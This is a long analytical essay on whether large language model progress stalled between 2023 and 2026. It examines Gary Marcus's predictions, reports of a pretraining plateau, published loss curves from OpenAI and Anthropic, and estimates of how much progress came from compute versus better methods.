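Language models still make up facts, though the errors have changed. Marcus reported in the same 2025 article that xAI's Grok 3 had given him a confident account of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened. Reasoning training did not reliably help at first. In OpenAI's own tests in April 2025, 33% of its reasoning model o3's answers to a set of questions about public figures contained made-up facts, roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. The tests were deliberately difficult and excluded web search, so rates would have been lower in ordinary use.

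By November 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) described Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" an AGI, in the limited sense of matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The model still fell well behind people in places, but no longer mainly through simple errors or made-up facts. This is the judgment of one experienced user with early access, and it doesn't include an error rate. Epoch AI's example of the botched experiment suggests that the old mistakes may be giving way to errors of interpretation, which can be harder to spot than an imaginary earthquake. The missing answers in that experiment were real, but GPT-6 Astra misunderstood their cause and based a false conclusion on them.

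Marcus's claim that made-up facts were "not going away" is therefore true so far, but it was a very safe prediction, because a single invented fact is enough to confirm it even if models become more accurate than people. The claim about reliability is more useful, since an employer can decide how many errors a job allows. The models still make too many errors for most of Epoch AI's work.

### Did the gains come from scale?

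Marcus denies that progress since 2022 refutes his essay. In a May 2026 post, Marcus (2026) called its substance "100% correct", saying that he had argued only that purely scaling language models would not lead to AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. At least one researcher did hold the view he was attacking. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

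Reasoning models are his main example. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, written in February 2025, he argued that OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had needed new techniques to build them, as he had predicted. DeepSeek's R1 also used fixed rules to check some of its answers during training, which he counted as a neurosymbolic method. Reports in November 2024 that pretraining gains were slowing had already encouraged him. He admitted, though, that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". Deep Research is OpenAI's tool for writing research reports.

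His other main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus described a 3,167-line section of its leaked source code, with 486 branch points in the style of classical AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

This overstates the role of the surrounding software. Almost every program contains IF-THEN rules, so by this standard nearly any useful product that includes a neural network is neurosymbolic. The rules in Claude Code manage the model's work, but the model writes the programs. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, nine months before the jump that Fowler describes, and the major change that November was a new model.

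Lean is a better example for Marcus, because it does something the model can't do reliably for itself. But the division of labor is almost the reverse of what he expected. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning would prove to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. In the recent proofs, the neural network does much of the creative searching, and the symbolic program mostly checks the results.

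Reasoning training partly supports both sides. It was a new method, so Marcus was right that developers needed more than larger pretraining runs. But it started from a pretrained language model, required a great deal of compute, and worked better as developers added more. Someone who forecast in 2022 that large neural networks would keep improving with more compute would have been right, even without foreseeing how developers would use that compute.

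A new training method can fix a failing such as multiplication without more scale or symbolic tools. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) claimed that language models would not truly understand multiplication however much data they trained on. It discussed a 2-billion-parameter model that still made many mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues taught the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They trained it to write out the intermediate steps, then gradually removed those steps until it could give the answer directly. Ordinary training failed beyond four digits. Marcus was right that more of the same data would not solve the problem, but the obstacle was the training method, not the type of network. He could still reply that 99% accuracy isn't true understanding.

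### Which claims were precise enough to score?

Marcus graded the essay himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), going through it almost line by line and marking most of it "still true" or still open. He would have changed little except to update the examples and slightly soften the title. But many of the lines he graded were descriptions of AI in 2022 or general opinions, such as that few fields have seen more hype, which could remain true through almost any amount of progress. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he acknowledged that he had not got everything right, but the mistake he named was financial. AI companies had kept their high valuations much longer than he expected.

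The table separates claims that someone could have tested from those that depend on how a reader interprets them.

| Claim | Precise enough to score? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may be near its scaling limits (Marcus, 2022) | Barely, since it has no date or measure | Wrong if it meant that no large gains were left |
| Pure scaling will not produce AGI (Marcus, 2022) | No, without an agreed test for AGI and a pure-scaling experiment | Open |
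| Nobody has a serious solution to compositionality (Marcus, 2023) | Only for a named task | Out of date for formal proofs and much programming |
| Models will keep making up facts (Marcus, 2023) | Yes, but one error confirms it | Right |
| Models will remain unreliable (Marcus, 2023) | Yes, for a job with a set standard | Right for much professional work |
| Errors make long answers almost certain to fail (LeCun, 2023) | Yes | Wrong |
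| More data will not teach multiplication (Marcus, 2023) | Yes, if correct answers count as understanding | Wrong about what the networks can learn, right that they needed a better method |
| Reasoning training will help mainly where answers are checkable (Marcus, 2025) | Fairly | Mostly right so far |

The critics did worst when they claimed that the design of language models made a particular task impossible. Their predictions that a weakness would persist held up better, partly because such predictions are easier to get right. The 2025 forecast is the most impressive of the correct ones, because rapid progress in open-ended work could have proved it wrong within two years.

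## Did pretraining stall between 2023 and 2025?

Until late 2024, most people who predicted a plateau worked outside the leading AI companies. Then, within five days, three news organizations reported that the companies' own employees were disappointed with their newest models. These reports are the strongest evidence for the plateau view, and training figures OpenAI published two years later give them some support.

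### What reporters learned in November 2024

On November 9, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 after only a fifth of its training. But after further training, its improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's had been over GPT-3, and some employees thought it might be no better than GPT-4 at programming. The site also reported that OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as good new text ran short.

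Two days later, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had long been one of the best-known believers in scale, but he now called the 2010s the age of scaling and said, "Everyone is looking for the next thing." On November 13, Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify, and Anthropic never released it.

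The reporters relied heavily on unnamed sources. Sutskever also had a stake, because he had just founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, to try a different approach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that "there is no wall", but his stake was at least as large. The reports are still hard to dismiss, mainly because three competitors seem to have run into the same problem at about the same time.

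At a research conference that December, Sutskever predicted that pretraining "as we know it" would end. He compared human text to a fossil fuel, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. This repeated the earlier argument about running out of text. It was a forecast, whereas his remark to Reuters described something that had already happened.

The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for its new model, and that a six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone. OpenAI's researchers decided that public text was not varied enough, so the company hired people to write new code and solve mathematics problems. OpenAI could evidently afford the training, but the results disappointed it.

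### Why two skeptics would not declare scaling dead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had expected something like this. In *AI scaling myths*, a June 2024 essay, they wrote that scaling would run out and that the only question was when. They pointed out that scaling laws predict loss, not the abilities people care about, and that developers were running short of good data. They also saw customers pushing companies toward smaller, cheaper models. On this last argument, a company may stop building larger models because nobody will pay to use them, even if the scaling laws still hold.

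In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), they and their colleague Benedikt Ströbl called it premature to declare scaling dead, though the first two might have been expected to welcome the November reports. Industry leaders had promised for years that scaling would continue and then changed their story within weeks, which the three took as a reason not to trust insiders' forecasts at all. They expected further gains from letting models reason for longer, mostly in areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers are clearly right or wrong. They also thought the debate mattered less than people supposed, because companies take a long time to turn new abilities into useful products.

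These judgments have aged well. The argument about customers turned out to be especially useful for understanding what OpenAI did next.

### The reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, the company's standard model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, understood each 0.5 increase in the version number to mean about ten times as much pretraining compute. He found GPT-4.5 slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. He then asked his followers to compare unlabeled answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 to five prompts, and they preferred GPT-4's answers on four.

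Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. The much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks developers cared about.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after Altman compared it to an expert with a PhD. Many users thought it was only a small improvement, and some missed the friendlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon restored for paying customers. A fault on the first day also sent many questions to weaker versions of the model. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and the New Yorker published an article about what would happen if AI did not get much better.

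But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, because OpenAI does not seem to have scaled it up. That September, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller model.

The disappointment also depended on which earlier model people had in mind. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic benchmark gains in both. The comparison is somewhat generous, since it uses the tests that were prominent in each period. But OpenAI had already released much of the improvement over GPT-4 in models between the two. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, only three points above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

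Those names also made it hard to see how little new pretraining was happening. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess at how the models are related. It lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's recent base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. OpenAI made reasoning models such as o1 by training a base model further, so a new product didn't require a new pretraining run. In November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o, in May 2024.

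### OpenAI's loss figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards, and decided this outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

The test is code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of its training data. Private code works well for this because a model may have memorized public text, which would make its predictions look better than they are. OpenAI had used such measures internally for some time. Weights & Biases, which sells software for training models, reported that the GPT-4.5 team trusted loss more than benchmarks.

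The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the average probability the model gave to the correct token. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are lower than those in the Chinchilla calculation.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
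|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out 14 months later. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a loss close to GPT-4's, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. OpenAI could therefore build a better base model in early 2025, but it was too expensive for most customers.

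Models can also improve by becoming cheaper to run, even if their loss stays flat. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original input price. If the price roughly followed the cost of running the model, OpenAI had learned to reach the same loss much more cheaply.

GPT-4.5 looks somewhat disappointing by the standard of the scaling laws, as the reports about Orion implied. GPT-4 used about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 about ten times that of GPT-4, according to Karpathy's rule. The first step lowered the loss by 0.08 and the second by 0.034. Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about two-thirds as much as the one before, so the second step should have lowered it by about 0.053.

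However, a small change in measurement could account for the difference. With GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, which usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens. A longer token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces 2% fewer tokens for this code, GPT-4.5's loss on the old scale would be about 0.858, and its gain over GPT-4 would be 0.052, almost exactly what the formula implies. The published figures therefore don't show whether the scaling law failed for GPT-4.5. The flat stretch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 is harder to explain this way unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

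### The sudden fall in 2026

The loss began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and six months at the later one.

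The exact ratio is uncertain. According to Techkoll, METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The data cover only 13 models, and a line with one bend needs four fitted numbers (its starting level, its two slopes and the date of the bend). The fit also leaves out the unreleased internal model at the end of the chart. The slow period was itself uneven, with a large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and a nearly flat trend for much of the time after that.

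Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small. An artifact could arise, for example, if recent models wrote some of the test code. Closely related models would probably predict that code more easily, which would make later models look better. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the code is private. This effect seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, since the newer models are also much better at mathematics.

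In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. It suggests that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. In this account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and do larger runs on the many chips it had bought in the meantime. GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months, which was enough time for a larger run, since outside estimates are that a company's largest training runs last three or four months. In the same comment, gw criticizes METR for leaving out this explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

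This account fits the public evidence better than a sudden sevenfold speedup in OpenAI's research. If a model reached a loss of 0.76 around September 2026, the loss would have fallen by an average of about 0.043 a year over the three and a half years since GPT-4. That is about twice METR's earlier rate and a little over a quarter of its later one. A company that made roughly steady research progress but released most of the benefit late would produce a curve like this.

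Another possibility is that AI sped up the work on pretraining, since AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Pachocki wrote that a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, and he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the 2026 rate, or about three years at the earlier rate. If the 2026 fall in loss came mostly from a backlog, it should slow noticeably in 2027, but faster research would keep it going.

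### Anthropic's curve has no such stall

Anthropic published its models' losses on December 4, 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, called loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warned that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A developer can also change the loss without improving the model, for example by altering the format of the test, as oaoage explains.

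*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. This curve and OpenAI's are comparable only in shape. According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before that while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

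Anthropic did have its own pause in pretraining progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the versions known as 3.6 and 3.7, which it released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost the same loss. Bloomberg reported the trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus during the same period. The three Sonnets still scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, so users got better models with almost no improvement in pretraining.

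Google has published no comparable curve, but its engineers disputed that pretraining had stopped working. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited its improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pretraining and better post-training. He described the improvement as one of the largest the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Vinyals had a product to promote, but Epoch AI's figures do show a large gain, from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in under eight months. However, an ECI score doesn't distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

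### Capabilities sped up while the loss was nearly flat

Progress on broad measures of AI ability sped up between 2023 and 2025, when it should have plateaued if OpenAI's pretraining had been its main source. The best available score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon had been doubling every seven months. For models released from 2024 on, it doubled about every three and a half months.

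| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend | When the trend changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | February 2026 |
| Best ECI score | Rises about 8 points a year | Rises about 15 points a year | Spring 2024 |
| METR time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.5 months | 2024 |
| WeirdML V2, a programming test | One steady trend | The same trend | No change found |

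Epoch AI examined four measures and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. In those months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out long chains of reasoning, and companies used more compute for each answer. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, continued along a single straight line. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

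WeirdML is a reason not to treat the speed-up as universal. The ECI and the time horizon also aren't fully independent, because both reward the programming and reasoning that developers were training for. If developers concentrated on abilities that tests measure well, both measures would rise faster than general ability. The speed-up still seems real for mathematics and programming, where later models solved problems that no earlier model could.

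The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI results by developer. The 2024 speed-up came mostly from OpenAI, whose models held most of the top scores for a while. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

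Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had already produced the same jump at OpenAI. The usual explanation, according to nostalgebraist, is that coding agents now help to develop AI. The scores show two companies that each sped up once, rather than a whole field that sped up twice, which would have made progress about four times as fast as the original trend. The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist admits, but splitting them by company makes the recent acceleration look less mysterious.

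### Why the measures disagree

OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while its models' abilities improved faster, and when the loss began to fall quickly, the ECI's growth did not speed up again. METR's capability index showed no change in 2026 either. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note on December 5, 2026, which Techkoll describes.

The quality of a base model is distinct from how well the finished model uses additional output. A model that can plan, notice mistakes and try again gains a lot from writing more tokens, while another with the same pretraining loss may only ramble. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve this skill and leave the loss almost unchanged. That would explain how o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o 127 with roughly equal losses, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Both kinds of progress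 raise scores on the ECI and METR's index, because these measures let models use output tokens flexibly.

A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a steady trend. Suppose better use of output added 12 points to the index in 2025 and better pretraining added 3, while in 2026 they added 6 and 9. The index would rise by 15 points in both years, even though pretraining's contribution tripled.

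The note is a hypothesis, and METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The hypothesis could be tested by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly in 2024 and 2025 and much faster in 2026. The steady WeirdML results fit the first half of this prediction, although WeirdML limits attempts, which is not quite the same as limiting tokens.

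If the hypothesis is correct, gains from using output better must have slowed in 2026, because otherwise faster pretraining would have made the indexes rise more steeply. In that case, the end of the pretraining slowdown may have hidden a second one, which would be some reason to doubt that rapid progress will continue.

### What slowed, and would more money have helped?

The 2024 reports of a slowdown in pretraining were right about OpenAI, where it was serious. For nearly three years, the base models in its main products got only slightly better at predicting text. The slowdown was patchier elsewhere. Anthropic had a shorter pause and chose not to release one model, and Google had at least one disappointing version of Gemini before it reported large gains. But AI as a whole did not slow down, since the models' measured abilities were improving faster than before.

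By OpenAI's figures, its latest model in December 2025 was barely better at prediction than the one it released in March 2023. Raschka therefore goes too far in the other direction when he takes these figures as confirmation that pretraining "is not plateauing" and adds that it had merely become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. His description is fair only for 2026.

Lack of money doesn't explain much of the slow period. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, more than ten times the reported computing cost of a six-month training run. In a conversation with the GPT-4.5 team in April 2025, Altman said compute no longer limited the best model OpenAI could produce. One of his colleagues said data had become more of a constraint. The company needed better data and a training method that worked at a larger scale, and paying people to look for these didn't guarantee that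 they would find them.

Money mattered more once a model was finished. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, Altman said the company had run out of chips and could not offer the model to all its paying customers at once. More chips would have let OpenAI serve more of them, and cheaper computing might have made a large model worth continuing to offer. As Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested, a company can stop scaling because its customers prefer cheaper models.

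Investment played a larger role in the later recovery, though it isn't clear how large. If gw is right, OpenAI's new chips helped lower the loss only after its researchers had fixed pretraining. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. That chart would show how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger runs, but OpenAI has not published it.

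## How much of the progress came from spending, and how much from better methods?

Researchers have used public data to estimate how much of the field's progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. In the more recent estimates, better methods contributed slightly more than extra compute, but the margins of error are huge. The two causes are also harder to separate than they appear in the formulas, because companies spend much of their money on finding better methods.

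### How to put a number on better methods

Researchers can't measure improvements in methods directly, so they measure how much compute the improvements save. If a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a given level of performance one year and a third of that the next, efficiency has grown threefold. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the total efficiency gain since a reference year, which is how much compute a developer would have needed to match the model using that year's methods.

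The best-known early estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results for 230 models, 103 of them Transformers, and fitted a loss formula that allows methods to improve over time. Over nine years, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 20,000-fold, or threefold a year. The switch to the Transformer equalled nearly two years of progress at that rate. They thought growth in compute had probably contributed more than better methods in the most recent years. But their data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, so the estimate leaves out what reinforcement learning has added since.

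In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured ability instead of loss. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to the maximum. The researchers therefore used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, the approach behind the ECI. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65.

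They then related ability to compute with the formula

C = k ln F + b

Here C is the model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k requires models that a developer built in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to ability.

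Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's gain through compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), which is why efficiency is estimated to grow sixfold a year.

In this formula, "methods" means everything except training compute. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times GPT-4's compute, so compute explains 0.39 of its 0.49 gain and methods explain the other 0.10. GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 with probably less training compute than GPT-4.5, so that whole gain is attributed to methods, even if much of it came from OpenAI buying better training tasks or letting the model think longer.

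The sixfold figure is also very uncertain. The original Llama family implies fivefold growth a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their range runs from 1-fold, meaning no improvement, to 50-fold.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly developers can match an existing model. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a December 2025 post, Scher looked at several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the minimum compute required fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

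Better methods can quickly reduce the compute needed to train a model. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve 40-fold in a year.

A developer that matches an earlier result has several advantages over the one that reached it first. It knows the result is achievable and may know roughly how the first developer achieved it. It can also train a small model on text generated by a large one, so some of the compute behind the small model is counted in another developer's total. Newer developers may also have trained their models for the benchmarks in the index, some of which did not exist when the older models came out.

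The method is sensitive to unusual models too. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, and as Scher notes, researchers did not discover a tenfold improvement in that week. Dropping Grok 3 and a large Llama model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold, so these two models don't explain the high figures by themselves. But the rates at individual score levels range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and Scher's estimate of 20-fold has a range of 2 to 200.

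| What the researchers compared | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| Abilities of the most capable models | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Abilities of the models with the best methods for their size | About 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| Least compute needed to match an existing ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The last row is relevant to how quickly a dangerous ability might spread to smaller developers. It is much less relevant to how the best models improved, because the leaders had nobody to copy. The estimates of threefold to ninefold are the appropriate ones for dividing progress at the frontier between spending and better methods.

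### Dividing the growth

Effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, so their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold, and compute's share of the growth is

ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 6) ≈ 46%

If efficiency grows only threefold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, compute accounts for 58% of the progress. The 4.5-fold rate lies between the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 and Epoch AI's estimate for a wider set of models. Ho and colleagues' figures imply about the same rate. The best models gained 0.55 a year in ability, and better methods accounted for 0.297 of that. The remaining 0.253 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

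Some of the growth in compute came from falling prices and would have happened without larger budgets. If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, spending only has to triple each year for compute to grow 4.5-fold. The table separates the effect of falling prices from that of higher spending.

| Efficiency gain per year | Share from higher spending | Share from cheaper computing | Share from better methods |
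|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 42% | 15% | 42% |
| 6-fold | 34% | 12% | 54% |
| 9-fold | 30% | 11% | 59% |

By this calculation, higher spending on training runs directly accounts for about a third, perhaps two-fifths, of the growth in effective compute. The uncertainty in the sixfold estimate matters more than the choice of row, because compute would account for all of the growth if the true figure were 1-fold and only 28% if it were 50-fold.

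### Anthropic's unusually small training runs

Information from inside Anthropic suggests that better methods contributed more than spending. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. The 10^26 FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a company clarification cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

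A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used less than five times GPT-4's compute. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, that extra compute adds at most 0.26 to ability, about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was presumably at least as capable as GPT-5. So training compute can explain only about a quarter of its improvement over GPT-4, or 30% with the highest of the three values of k.

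This is better evidence than the field-wide averages, but the statement covers most of the year's models, not all of them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. If they did, the company's best models may owe more to compute than its typical ones do.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic believed it trained its models more efficiently than its rivals. That claim flatters the company, but he used the figures to argue for stricter rules. Anthropic wants regulation of large developers to begin at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and expects the change to affect it more than most other companies. Kaplan and McCandlish were also listed first and second on the 2020 scaling-law paper,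 so neither has an obvious reason to play down scale.

Yet Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute was nearly $10 billion. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $200 million at the rough price estimated for Grok 4, and less at 2026 prices. Much of the bill was for serving customers, but it also covered the experiments that made small training runs so effective. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

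### Better data, better designs and reinforcement learning

Better methods include both better training data and better models, and Patel and Han tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, while the latest was far larger and had been filtered by a trained classifier. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

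With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, six years of better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. The two worked almost independently, so a new recipe helped even without new data. Together they were equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute, or only 1.9-fold a year, which is well below even the threefold estimate.

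The total may be low because the experiment was small. Its models used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and many improvements in model design are useful mainly in large runs. Patel and Han say the main contribution of these improvements was probably to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and researchers have found ways around each problem. A small experiment captures almost none of the benefit of these solutions. It may overstate the benefit of careful data selection, since filtering helps small models most.

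Pretraining also accounts for only part of the progress. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 allow an unusually direct comparison between a larger pretraining run and more reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, while GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining and a lower loss, scored 137. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 and 149.

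A much larger pretraining run added 10 points, while reasoning training and longer answers added 22. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. This is the most damaging comparison available for forecasts that models would plateau because pretraining was becoming too expensive, since OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models.

Reinforcement learning also uses compute, though, and the models it produces take longer to answer. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that this extra answering time has probably sped up progress, and that some recent models keep improving even when they get more compute for a task than they ever had during training. Their owners can therefore buy better results after training. The calculations above attribute all of this improvement to better methods because they include only training compute, and Scher's figures mostly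 leave out even post-training compute.

### Why the split is not clean

The decomposition treats compute and methods as separate sources of growth, but there are good reasons to think that a developer who removed one would also lose some of the other's contribution.

Some methods save more compute at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At 2017 levels of compute, they estimated that it needed about 77 times less. But the gain from a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, was about the same at every scale they tested.

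The Transformer provides a larger benefit now than it would have if compute had stopped growing when it appeared. A researcher who measures that benefit at today's scale will therefore credit better methods with a gain that also required a larger budget.

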